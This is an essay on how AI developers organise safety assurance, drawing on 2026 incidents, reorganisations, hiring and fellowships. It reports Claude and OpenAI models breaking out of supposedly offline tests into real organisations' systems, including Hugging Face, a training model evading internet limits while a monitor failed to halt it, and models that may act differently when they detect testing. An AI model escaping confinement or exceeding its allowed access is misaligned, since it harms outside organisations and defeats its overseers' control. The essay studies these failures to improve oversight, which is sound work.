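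Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a useful test of the hypothesis. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests in an environment provided by the contractor Irregular. In its spring security work, Anthropic had overlooked some outside tests, including these.

The security work is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that low-status work is left undone. From early April, security took priority over other work, including research, wherever necessary, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic's staff did the unglamorous jobs of reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and retiring old configurations. However, Anthropic overlooked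 similar work on machines that another company had set up.

Status could still have mattered indirectly. Managers can make a tedious job important for a few months by declaring an emergency, but only if they think to list that job among the priorities. If the people who ran outside evaluations had little influence, perhaps nobody added their concerns to the list.

### Unclear ownership

The fault arose between Anthropic's responsibilities and Irregular's. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but whether this was true depended on Irregular's environment. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about it until late July. Either company could have tested the connections beforehand or read the records more thoroughly afterwards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the internet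 access as unintentional.

OpenAI had the same problem with the same contractor. In a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), it said that a configuration error at Irregular had let an OpenAI model reach the internet and exploit a real website. So a status ranking peculiar to Anthropic probably isn't the whole explanation. But the two cases aren't independent evidence, because both developers relied on the same contractor to keep the tests offline.

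### A risk that seemed small

Anthropic may also have considered these tests and decided other work was more urgent. It admits that a test containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data or the company's sensitive systems. Much of the spring security work protected model weights and customer data, whose theft would have hurt Anthropic directly. The break-ins mainly hurt other organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them.

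The timing fits this explanation well. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. Reading test records was no more likely to lead to promotion than it had been two days earlier, and the companies presumably still divided responsibilities the same way, but there was new evidence about how dangerous such tests could be. The public attention might also have been enough to make the task a priority, whatever had caused its neglect.

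The speed of the review suggests that a shortage of staff was not the main obstacle to checking the records. The method was a problem, though, because earlier reviews generally covered only a sample. The break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later examined. A random tenth of those runs would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a random hundredth about 6%. Checking each environment's connections before the tests began would have been far more reliable.

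Even the July review missed an incident. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's systems in January. The AI agents the company had used to search for relevant records had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports the scale of the wider search that followed. By July, this work was urgent and clearly Anthropic's responsibility, so the difficulty of the search explains the missed incident better than neglect does. The weakness also existed in January, before the spring security work, so moving staff to that work cannot have created it.

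### How to tell the explanations apart

Anthropic's public statements support two of the explanations, unclear ownership and an underestimated risk. They contain no direct evidence of low status, but a company would be unlikely to mention that publicly. Internal records could distinguish between the explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Low status | Someone was responsible for the check and knew it was important, but kept postponing it for work that counted towards promotion | Give credit for the check in pay and promotion |
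| Unclear ownership | Neither the contract nor internal plans said who should confirm that test machines were offline, or each company believed the other would do it | Name one person to do it |
| Risk judged to be small | Security plans from early April listed outside evaluations and gave reasons for leaving them until later | Change how the company assesses risks |

One incident may fit several of these explanations, so comparing many tasks would be more convincing. Suppose a company has 40 regular checks, of which half have a named owner and half are prestigious, with no connection between the two. If ten checks are overdue, and nine of those have no owner while five are prestigious, unclear ownership explains the delays much better than low status does. The company would also have to compare the risk ratings of the overdue checks with those of the others.

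The explanations can also cause one another. Staff who run outside tests may know that the machines are badly configured, but managers may not ask them when deciding which risks are serious. The plan would then rate the risk as low partly because those staff have low status. An investigator would therefore need to check whether anyone had raised the problem before July, what position that person held and how managers responded.

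Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to verifying that the environment is isolated before each evaluation and monitoring the model continuously as it works. Anthropic also says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. With these changes, Anthropic is treating the risk as serious and making it clearer who is responsible for the checks, but it isn't making the checks more rewarding for the people who do them. If low status was an important cause, staff will start to skip the checks once public attention fades, even though they will still be formally responsible for them.

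## Should assurance be a separate department or part of every team?

A check can fail even when a specific person is responsible for it, if that person works for someone who would rather not hear the result. Embedded assurance places assurance staff or duties inside the teams that build the product. Under independent assurance, staff report to someone other than the manager whose product they check. A company can have both, because staff can work within a product team and report to someone outside it.

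| | Works alongside the builders | Works apart from them |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the product's manager | An engineer who helps to build a model and also tests it | A test laboratory that the product manager runs |
| Answers to someone else | A security engineer who sits with the product team but whose boss is the head of security | An internal auditor |

The case for embedding is mostly about where people work, and the case for independence is about whom they answer to.

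### The argument for embedding

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, as its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, prepared to leave. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the change would give safety staff earlier influence on decisions about models. In a memo quoted by a little-known newsletter in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Chen also wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter.

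Shorter development cycles strengthen the case for embedding assurance staff in each team. Suppose a model has ten serious faults, each of which takes one day to fix while engineers are still designing the training but ten days once training is over. Embedded staff find eight during the design stage, and the team fixes them in eight days, so the model ships with two faults. A separate department that sees only the finished model finds nine, which would take 90 days to fix. If the model must launch in 30 days, the team can fix only three of them, and the model ships with seven faults.

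Embedded staff also learn things nobody writes down. Someone who attends design meetings may hear that a server change will stop certain logs from arriving, weeks before a separate department would notice they were missing.

Another argument against a separate safety department is that other engineers may assume safety is no longer their concern. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has said that safety is everyone's job, and Anthropic says that it is not confined to one function. The engineer who writes the code that confines an AI agent can prevent more harm than a department that reviews the code a month later.

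But a job that belongs to everyone can easily go undone because each person may wait for someone else to do it, as in Babcock and colleagues' volunteering experiments. Making safety everyone's job therefore works only if someone assigns particular checks to particular people and gives them time. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI does this, since it answered neither Olson's questions about safety staff nor the Future of Life Institute's survey. The Verge reported in February 2026 that former employees thought the company was neglecting safety. They may have grievances, but xAI has published little evidence that they are wrong.

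### The argument for independence

A manager who controls a tester's pay and projects can overrule the tester's findings or move the tester to other work. The manager may do either in good faith, because someone who has promised a launch date will tend to interpret doubtful evidence favourably, and there is always other urgent work for the tester. NASA's reporting lines created a similar difficulty for its safety staff.

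The manager may never have to overrule anyone, because testers can foresee the reaction. Let p be the chance that a tester's suspicion is correct, g what the tester gains from a correct warning, and c what a false alarm costs the tester. Reporting the suspicion pays when pg > (1 − p)c, or

p > c/(g + c).

If a tester's boss is a product manager who minds a false alarm three times as much as they value a correct warning, the tester will report only suspicions that are more than 75% likely to be correct. If the boss is a head of assurance who values a correct warning three times as much as they mind a false alarm, the threshold is 25%. Given ten suspicions that are each 60% likely to be correct, the first tester reports none, so the product manager may sincerely believe that nobody has raised any concerns. The second tester reports all ten. On average, six of those will be real faults and four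 will be false alarms, which take up the builders' time.

Every company has someone in charge of both building and checking, even if only the chief executive, so an assurance team's independence is a matter of degree. At OpenAI, Glaese was responsible for both research and safety teams after the July change, and according to the newsletter, she reports to Chen.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows the kind of conflict such an executive has to settle. People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see when it examined what the company's agents had done. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who worked with METR, worried that the group would get too little access.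 OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry. Both concerns were reasonable. If a separate executive had been responsible for each, the disagreement would have gone to someone above them both, and neither would have had a reason to soften their case.

### Robinson's argument from aviation and nuclear power

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic about the company's "broken" culture. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

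He mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and improving the protections. He accepts that this worked well for chatbots. But a company that learns this way will make mistakes, and they become more serious as models become more capable. After an irreversible loss of control, the company would not be able to try again.

Robinson wants AI developers to have the redundancy of airports and nuclear power stations. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), a radio interview, he gives the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, but whose mistake doesn't cause a disaster because there are other safeguards. As an example of what happens without them, he cites a failure at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב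 את OpenAI ומזהיר*, an article in Hebrew, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but didn't automatically shut the model down, which it was supposed to do.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company continues to strengthen its safety practices to deal with the risks it sees today. This doesn't answer Robinson's objection that the company waits to see a risk before preparing for it.

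Redundancy is not the same as a separate department, since a company could put two checks inside one team. But checks under one manager can fail together. Suppose two reviews each miss 10% of serious faults. If they fail independently, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. Now suppose that in 5% of releases their common manager is so short of time that neither review finds anything. The chance of missing a fault becomes

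0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%.

Adding a third review under the same manager reduces this only to 5.1%. If the third reviewers report to someone else and keep working normally when the others are rushed, it falls to 0.6%.

American airline rules address this problem by barring mechanics from carrying out required inspections of their own work. An airline must also keep inspection separate from other maintenance, up to the level of the manager responsible for both. The rules don't require inspectors to work in a separate building or to have no experience as mechanics.

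The comparison is limited because airlines know from long experience which parts need a second inspection, while AI developers are still discovering how their models fail. Robinson points out that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently in use. If they do, a second team running the same kind of test would be misled in the same way as the first, regardless of whom it reported to.

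### What happened to OpenAI's separate teams

OpenAI has repeatedly set up separate teams to prepare for more capable AI and later moved their work elsewhere.

| Team | Purpose | History |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI far more capable than people | OpenAI announced it in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, after both its leaders had left |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most human work | OpenAI dispersed it in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left |
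| Mission Alignment | Explain the company's mission to staff and the public | OpenAI formed it in September 2024 and dispersed it in February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models | OpenAI created it in 2023 and had divided its work by subject by August 2026; whether the team still exists is disputed |

The teams affected by these changes did different work, although the changes are often listed together as evidence that OpenAI is giving up on safety. Superalignment did long-term research, while AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment mostly gave advice and explanations. Preparedness was the only team whose main job was testing the company's own models for severe risks, so its history matters most for choosing between embedded and independent assurance.

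Superalignment's end shows that a separate team can have too little influence. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote when he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted on a personal blog in *Sidebar*, 2026). He wanted the company to put more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparedness. His complaint was about priorities, which a new reporting line might not have changed.

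Aleksander Madry, the first leader of OpenAI's Preparedness team, ran it from 2023 until mid-2024, when the company moved him to a role focused on AI reasoning, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Senior management can therefore reassign the head of a separate team as easily as a product manager can reassign a tester. OpenAI hired another head of preparedness in early 2026.

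In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and the company described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

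The two accounts agree on more than this suggests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that nobody disputes the division of responsibility by subject, and that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin also writes that nobody appears to have lost a job, although Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts". The remaining dispute is whether several subject leaders under one head of safety are still a team.

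The name matters less than whether anyone assesses the risks together. If a model falls just short of the danger threshold in both hacking and self-improvement, each subject leader could correctly report that it had not crossed the threshold. But a model that can break into a data centre and use the chips there to train a successor may be more dangerous than one would judge from either result alone. Jain could combine the findings, if she has the time and staff. OpenAI's statement identifies who leads each subject but not who looks for dangers that involve more than one subject.

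OpenAI has also broken up a capability team. In *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, Ryan reports that in November 2026 the company moved its robotics staff into larger research and product groups because it thought its general models could handle robotics without a separate organisation. Breaking up a team is therefore weak evidence that the company cares little about the team's work. However, a decline in assurance work could be harder to notice than a decline in robotics, because OpenAI will see that its robots are worse but could mistake fewer warnings about a model for good news.

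Reorganisation also tends to coincide with experienced people leaving a company, and may cause it. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four departures from safety, ethics and related posts by mid-August, including Heidecke and Joshua Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment. Madry, who had left in May, announced in October that he was returning to work on safety with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Neither said what Madry's formal position would be.

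As these events show, one advantage of a separate team is that journalists notice when a company disperses it, and the company has to explain itself. If the company instead halved the time its product engineers spent on testing, outsiders would probably never find out.

### Independence from the employer

A separate department protects its staff from the product manager but not from the company. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired the safety researchers Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR. He says that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR.

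OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge which account is correct.

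Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, other staff may become more cautious about speaking. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. His report is second-hand and he has a stake in the matter, but one would expect this effect if staff don't know what the three did wrong, because testers who can't tell which conversations are allowed will avoid some that are.

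Moving safety staff to a different department would not solve this, because in Korbak's account the head of safety dismissed him. Written rules on what staff may tell auditors would help more, and Korbak has asked for them. A company could also require its board to approve the dismissal of senior assurance staff. This would make retaliation harder and give the company a more credible way to show that a dismissal was justified.

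### Evidence from banks

There is no good comparison between AI developers with embedded assurance and those with independent assurance, because there are few developers and they reorganise often. Banks provide a larger sample and resemble AI developers in one important way, since traders and lenders can earn a lot by taking risks that cause no losses for years.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.

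Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better profits and share returns. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets in the next. This suggests that strong risk managers did more than stop banks from doing business.

This result doesn't prove that the risk managers caused the difference. A cautious board may appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky loans, in which case the bank would have done well without the officer. Measuring the index a year earlier shows that the losses didn't come first, but a cautious board could still explain the difference.

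The index also combines independence with standing. A risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive probably has influence regardless of whom they report to. The results therefore support giving risk managers both, but can't show that a new reporting line would help a junior team with little influence. Banks also have decades of data on loans that went bad, so a risk manager can often quantify a risk. An AI evaluator who warns of something that has never happened has less evidence to cite, and may need more formal authority to have the same effect.

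### Three lines of defence

Many banks and other large companies organise these roles with a model called the three lines of defence. The first line is the teams that run the business, which are responsible for the risks they create. The second is the risk and compliance departments, which set standards, advise the operating teams and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else does what they claim and reports to the board of directors instead of to the managers it examines.

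In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes ways for AI companies to use the three lines of defense model. He argues that it could expose risks nobody covers, make risk management more effective and help boards oversee managers.

The shutdown failure that Robinson describes shows how the roles would differ. The team running the training would test the automatic shutdown before starting the run. A risk department would have made that test compulsory and would not let the run begin until it had seen the result. Months later, an auditor might pick ten training runs at random and find that three had no recorded test. The auditor would tell the board, which could ask why the risk department had let those runs begin.

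Under this model, builders keep responsibility for safety, as the advocates of embedding want. The risk department can disagree with them because it has a different boss, and the auditors can report if it stops doing so. OpenAI's July reorganisation brought the roles of builder and risk department closer together by putting research and safety teams under one vice president. Safety staff can also turn to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee, which received the fired researchers' open letter. How much protection these bodies offer depends on whether they receive bad news directly or only after Glaese's department has summarised it.

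Dividing assurance among builders, a risk department and auditors can fail when each group relies on the others. Builders may test less carefully because the risk department will look at the model anyway, while the risk department trusts the builders' tests. Auditors can then confirm that the paperwork is complete even though nobody has tested the model thoroughly. An annual audit is too slow for a company that changes its models every few weeks. A small developer may not have enough skilled people to fill three separate roles.

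### Combining the two

The example of the ten faults shows what a company can gain from using both designs. Embedded staff find eight faults during the design stage, and the team fixes them in eight days. An independent department then examines the finished model. If it finds one of the two remaining faults, the repair takes ten days, well within the 30 days before launch. The model then ships with one fault, which neither group could have achieved alone. The company has to pay for both, and the independent department still needs the power to delay the launch in case it finds more faults than the team can fix in time.

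Several arrangements combine closeness to the work with some independence, and each guards against a different failure.

| Arrangement | Failure it guards against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance engineers sit with the product team, but a separate head of assurance decides their pay and promotion | The product manager punishes or reassigns people who bring bad news | They may come to share the team's assumptions after a few years |
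| Builders test their own work, and a separate department can stop a release | Builders overlook their own mistakes, or managers ignore warnings | The department may find problems too late to fix cheaply |
| Internal auditors report to the board | The builders and the assurance department both neglect a task | Audits are infrequent, and the board may not act |
| Staff of an outside organisation work inside the company | The whole company has an interest in a favourable result | The company controls what they see and how long they stay |

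OpenAI has been trying the last of these. Hindustan Times reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had run a pilot in which researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work inside OpenAI but answer to their own organisations.

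Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, and whether the company would detect such attempts. Transluce has a narrower task and only six weeks. Its staff will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is close to an auditor's job because it examines the company's checks as well as its models.

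The assessors have less freedom than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule removes much of the advantage of working on site, since an employee with doubts about a test may not want the company to know who raised them. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

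Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also limit what it can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so in its two planned reports and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, although readers may not learn what the employees said.

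## How are people recruited, trained and moved into assurance?

Outside assessors leave after a few weeks or months, so a developer that wants continuous checking needs its own assurance staff. It can hire people who already have the skills, train newcomers, or move employees from other work. Moving employees is fastest, but they may lack the skills, and they usually return to their previous work.

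### The jobs on offer

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, Fortune reported (Rogelberg, 2025). The job was to reduce harms from AI in areas such as cybersecurity and users' mental health.

Other assurance jobs are closer to ordinary engineering. In January 2026, Anthropic was advertising for a *Software Engineer, Safeguards* to build systems that detect abuse by API customers and sometimes act against it automatically. It wanted at least five years' experience in software, preferably in catching spam, fraud or other abuse. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Detection & Response* investigates outside attacks and insider threats, and works some shifts on call. Anthropic would consider people with five years in security for this job, or three years in software engineering, with security experience only "a plus". People can gain most of this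 experience at a bank, an online shop or a social network, without training an AI model.

One of OpenAI's research jobs in assurance, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, involves turning real failures by AI agents into tests and training data. Applicants don't need experience in safety or alignment, but they need strong research or engineering skills and a good understanding of frontier models. Another, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, is in Preparedness, where staff predict what models will be able to do and try to have safeguards ready in time.

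### Does assurance pay less?

Epoch AI's analysis of job postings doesn't separate out assurance, so comparing pay means relying on individual advertisements. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026), for capability work, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026), for assurance, were posted five days apart in April 2026 and list the same salary range. But in OpenAI's *RE/RS, Data Understanding* (2026), posted a month later for research on pretraining data, the lowest salary equals the highest in the other two.

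The gap looks wider at Anthropic. The top salary in its *Research Engineer, Pretraining* listing is more than twice the top salary for the security engineer. The security engineer's range had not changed when the company listed the job again in *Security Engineer, Detection & Response* (2026). Anthropic's *Staff Software Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), for a more senior engineer, has a slightly higher range than the security job.

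| Company | Role | Kind of work | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Researcher, pretraining data | Capability | $445,000–$555,000 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, agent post-training | Capability | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, misalignment | Assurance | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, agent safety | Assurance | $380,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic | Research engineer, pretraining | Capability | $350,000–$850,000 |
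| Anthropic | Staff software engineer, safeguards | Assurance | $320,000–$485,000 |
| Anthropic | Software engineer, safeguards | Assurance | $320,000–$425,000 |
| Anthropic | Security engineer | Assurance | $300,000–$405,000 |

The Anthropic jobs differ in type of work as well as purpose, because the capability job is in research and the assurance jobs are in engineering. OpenAI's April pair were both research jobs, and their pay ranges were identical. Anthropic also advertised a research job on safeguards, *Research Engineer (Senior Staff+), Safeguards Labs* (2026). Its pay started at $350,000, the same as for pretraining, though it was for very senior staff. The companies may therefore be paying more for research than for engineering, whether the work is on capability or assurance. A fairer test would compare the pay of a safeguards engineer with that of an engineer of the same rank who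 builds product features.

The ranges also leave out equity, which can be worth more than the salary, and don't show where most salaries fall within them. A junior pretraining researcher might earn less than a senior security engineer. But someone who could do either job and expected the middle of each range would compare $600,000 with $352,500.

### Which skills are scarce?

MATS, a nonprofit that runs fellowships in AI safety research, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found plenty of promising juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations therefore preferred people who could already work alone, and relied heavily on references from colleagues they trusted. Some large organisations had the capacity to train more people, but internal limits on head count stopped them from hiring.

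A shortage of supervisors limits how fast a team can grow. Suppose a team has ten senior researchers, each of whom can supervise two juniors, and a junior needs two years to become a supervisor. The team can have 30 people now and 90 in two years. That would be fast for most employers, but too slow to keep pace with Anthropic's recent growth.

The interviews also showed that the largest AI companies treat safety research and its implementation as separate jobs. A researcher may find a way to make a model give fewer harmful answers, and an engineer then has to put it into the production system without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. MATS concluded that people can't study implementation outside the companies. The companies mostly fill implementation jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems.

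MATS had asked similar questions two years earlier. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (Kidd, 2024) describes 31 interviews, which lasted between half an hour and two hours, and sorts people into three types. Connectors create new lines of research, iterators run experiments quickly within an existing one, and amplifiers manage projects and help other researchers work better. MATS reported that safety teams at the largest developers ranked iterators above amplifiers, while independent safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff ranked amplifiers higher.

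By late 2025, employers still wanted iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years because AI would run more of the experiments. They also said that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code. Some therefore expected to need fewer juniors for technical work. That could worsen the shortage of supervisors, since today's juniors would be the ones supervising in five years.

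Both reports summarise impressions rather than counts, and MATS stands to benefit from the finding that fellowships are a good way to find staff. A reader who asked how well the 2024 predictions had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked. The three types also describe people in and around research, so they are little help to a manager who needs someone to watch for intruders or keep a classifier running.

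### Three fellowships

Anthropic launched its Fellows Program in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, all working on safety, according to its original announcement. Fellows now stay four months, and more than 200 have taken part. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that the programme has expanded from safety alone to five subjects. The University of Southern California's engineering school lists the same five for the group starting in January 2027 (USC Viterbi, 2026). Two of them, reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems, teach skills at least as useful for capability work as for assurance.

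MATS places its fellows with mentors from companies, universities and nonprofits. Its summer 2026 programme was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS has since moved to three groups a year, with programmes of 10 weeks in autumn and 12 weeks in winter. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a smaller pilot for outside researchers, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027.

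| | Anthropic Fellows Program | MATS | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | 10 to 12 weeks, with longer extensions for some | Nearly five months |
| Intake | More than 200 since early 2025 | About 120 in summer 2026 | Not stated |
| Subjects | Safety, security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, economics and policy | Seven tracks, including experiments, theory, policy, systems security and biosecurity | Evaluation, robustness, privacy, oversight of agents, severe misuse and others |
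| Expected result | Usually a paper | A research or field-building project | A paper, benchmark or dataset |
| Where people go | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic to work on safety | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security | The first group has not finished |

If 35% of 200 fellows joined Anthropic, that would be 70 people, a large number compared with the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found there in March 2026. Some of the 200 may not have finished yet, and others may have joined after March, so the share of safety staff who were once fellows can't be calculated from these numbers. Still, the programme seems to have become an important way into the company.

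It is harder to tell how much of this is due to training. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis, reports that about 2,200 people applied for the 120 places in summer 2026. People who can win one of those places might have found safety jobs anyway. In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, 32 said MATS had increased their research or technical skill, while 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 mentioned professional contacts and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary and attracted mostly successful alumni, but its results fit the interviews, in which employers said they rely on people they know. A fellowship may do as much to help employers find good researchers as to train researchers.

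### Do fellowships produce engineers?

Mostly they train researchers, as the selection process at MATS shows. For its track on experimental research in summer 2026, it gave each applicant a score of

0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S,

where R is research skill, T technical skill and S soft skills. Technical skill was in turn 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Software engineering therefore made up 10.5% of the total. An applicant who doubled their software score from 50 to 100 would gain about five points, roughly the same as an applicant with directly relevant experience who raised their research score from 50 to 60. If the experience was in a distant field, MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6, which would count against a security engineer from a bank.

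This makes sense for choosing people to write papers, and MATS had a separate track that summer for computing infrastructure. It now has one for systems security too, and Anthropic's programme includes security fellows. Companies sometimes use what fellows produce. For example, one Anthropic fellow's research on stopping new jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples became a key part of the safeguards on the company's models. Anthropic's safeguards research team also runs projects with both programmes.

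A security researcher who discovers a new attack hasn't necessarily learned to run a security department, which involves maintaining logs, replacing old software without interrupting the service, and deciding at night whether an alert is serious. OpenAI's fellows will have no access to the company's internal systems, so they can't practise these tasks there. People whom MATS interviewed wanted fellows to work together on large shared codebases, submitting changes as they would in a job. This would teach some of the missing skills without giving outsiders access to a company's model weights.

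None of these fellowships is designed for capability staff who already work at an AI company and want to learn assurance. There is little public evidence about how such staff learn it, though some clearly learn on the job. During the April freeze, Anthropic made the people who had built training environments responsible for testing and fixing them. OpenAI's agent safety job is open to researchers from other fields, who would work closely with the capability teams. In both cases, how much people learn from doing the work depends on whether someone experienced has time to show them what they missed.

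### Anthropic's spring reassignment

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, an article about the company's response to the July incidents, describes Anthropic as "seconding 150 product engineers" to security. But according to Anthropic, the effort began in early April, and most teams had met the criteria for returning to their earlier work by early summer. Anthropic's review of its test records, which uncovered the break-ins, began only on 23 July. The secondment is therefore better evidence of how the company reacts to a danger it foresees than of how it reacts to an accident, although Anthropic published these dates after the break-ins had become public.

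The security team was concerned about the growing use of AI agents inside the company. It was also concerned because Claude Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and because the company was building new infrastructure so quickly that a security effort of fixed size would fall behind.

If Anthropic had between 3,200 and 4,050 employees at the time, as estimates from its later filing suggest, the 150 engineers were about 4% or 5% of its staff. The company diverted more effort than that percentage shows, because it also moved some researchers and stopped most work on new features. Anthropic doesn't say how many researchers moved, or whether any stayed.

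It lists what the company-wide effort achieved. Some of the changes need little upkeep, while others last only if someone keeps working on them.

| Change | Purpose | Work needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data | Gives a thief fewer accounts worth stealing | Removing access that people no longer need |
| Computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default | Makes it harder to send stolen data out | Reviewing requests for exceptions |
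| Internal services that verify one another's identity | Stops an intruder's program from posing as a trusted one | Making sure new services do the same |
| Retirement of old configurations and shared services | Removes weak points that attackers could use | Little, until today's systems grow old |
| Tighter isolation of computing jobs | Contains an intruder or a misbehaving model | Repeated tests as models get better at escaping |
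| More detailed monitoring of individual machines | Reveals unexpected behaviour as it happens | Investigating alerts at any hour |

Anthropic gives no measurements with the list. It doesn't disclose how many accounts lost access, how many still have it, or what a team had to achieve before it could return. Outsiders can therefore see what kind of work people did, but not how much safer the company became. The list also omits outside evaluations, which the effort overlooked.

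After the July incidents, Anthropic said that it needed better defences even more urgently than it had believed and that it was redoubling its efforts. It may have been responding to new information about what models can do. Its statement also suggests that a few months of intensive work had not been enough.

### Temporary moves or permanent posts?

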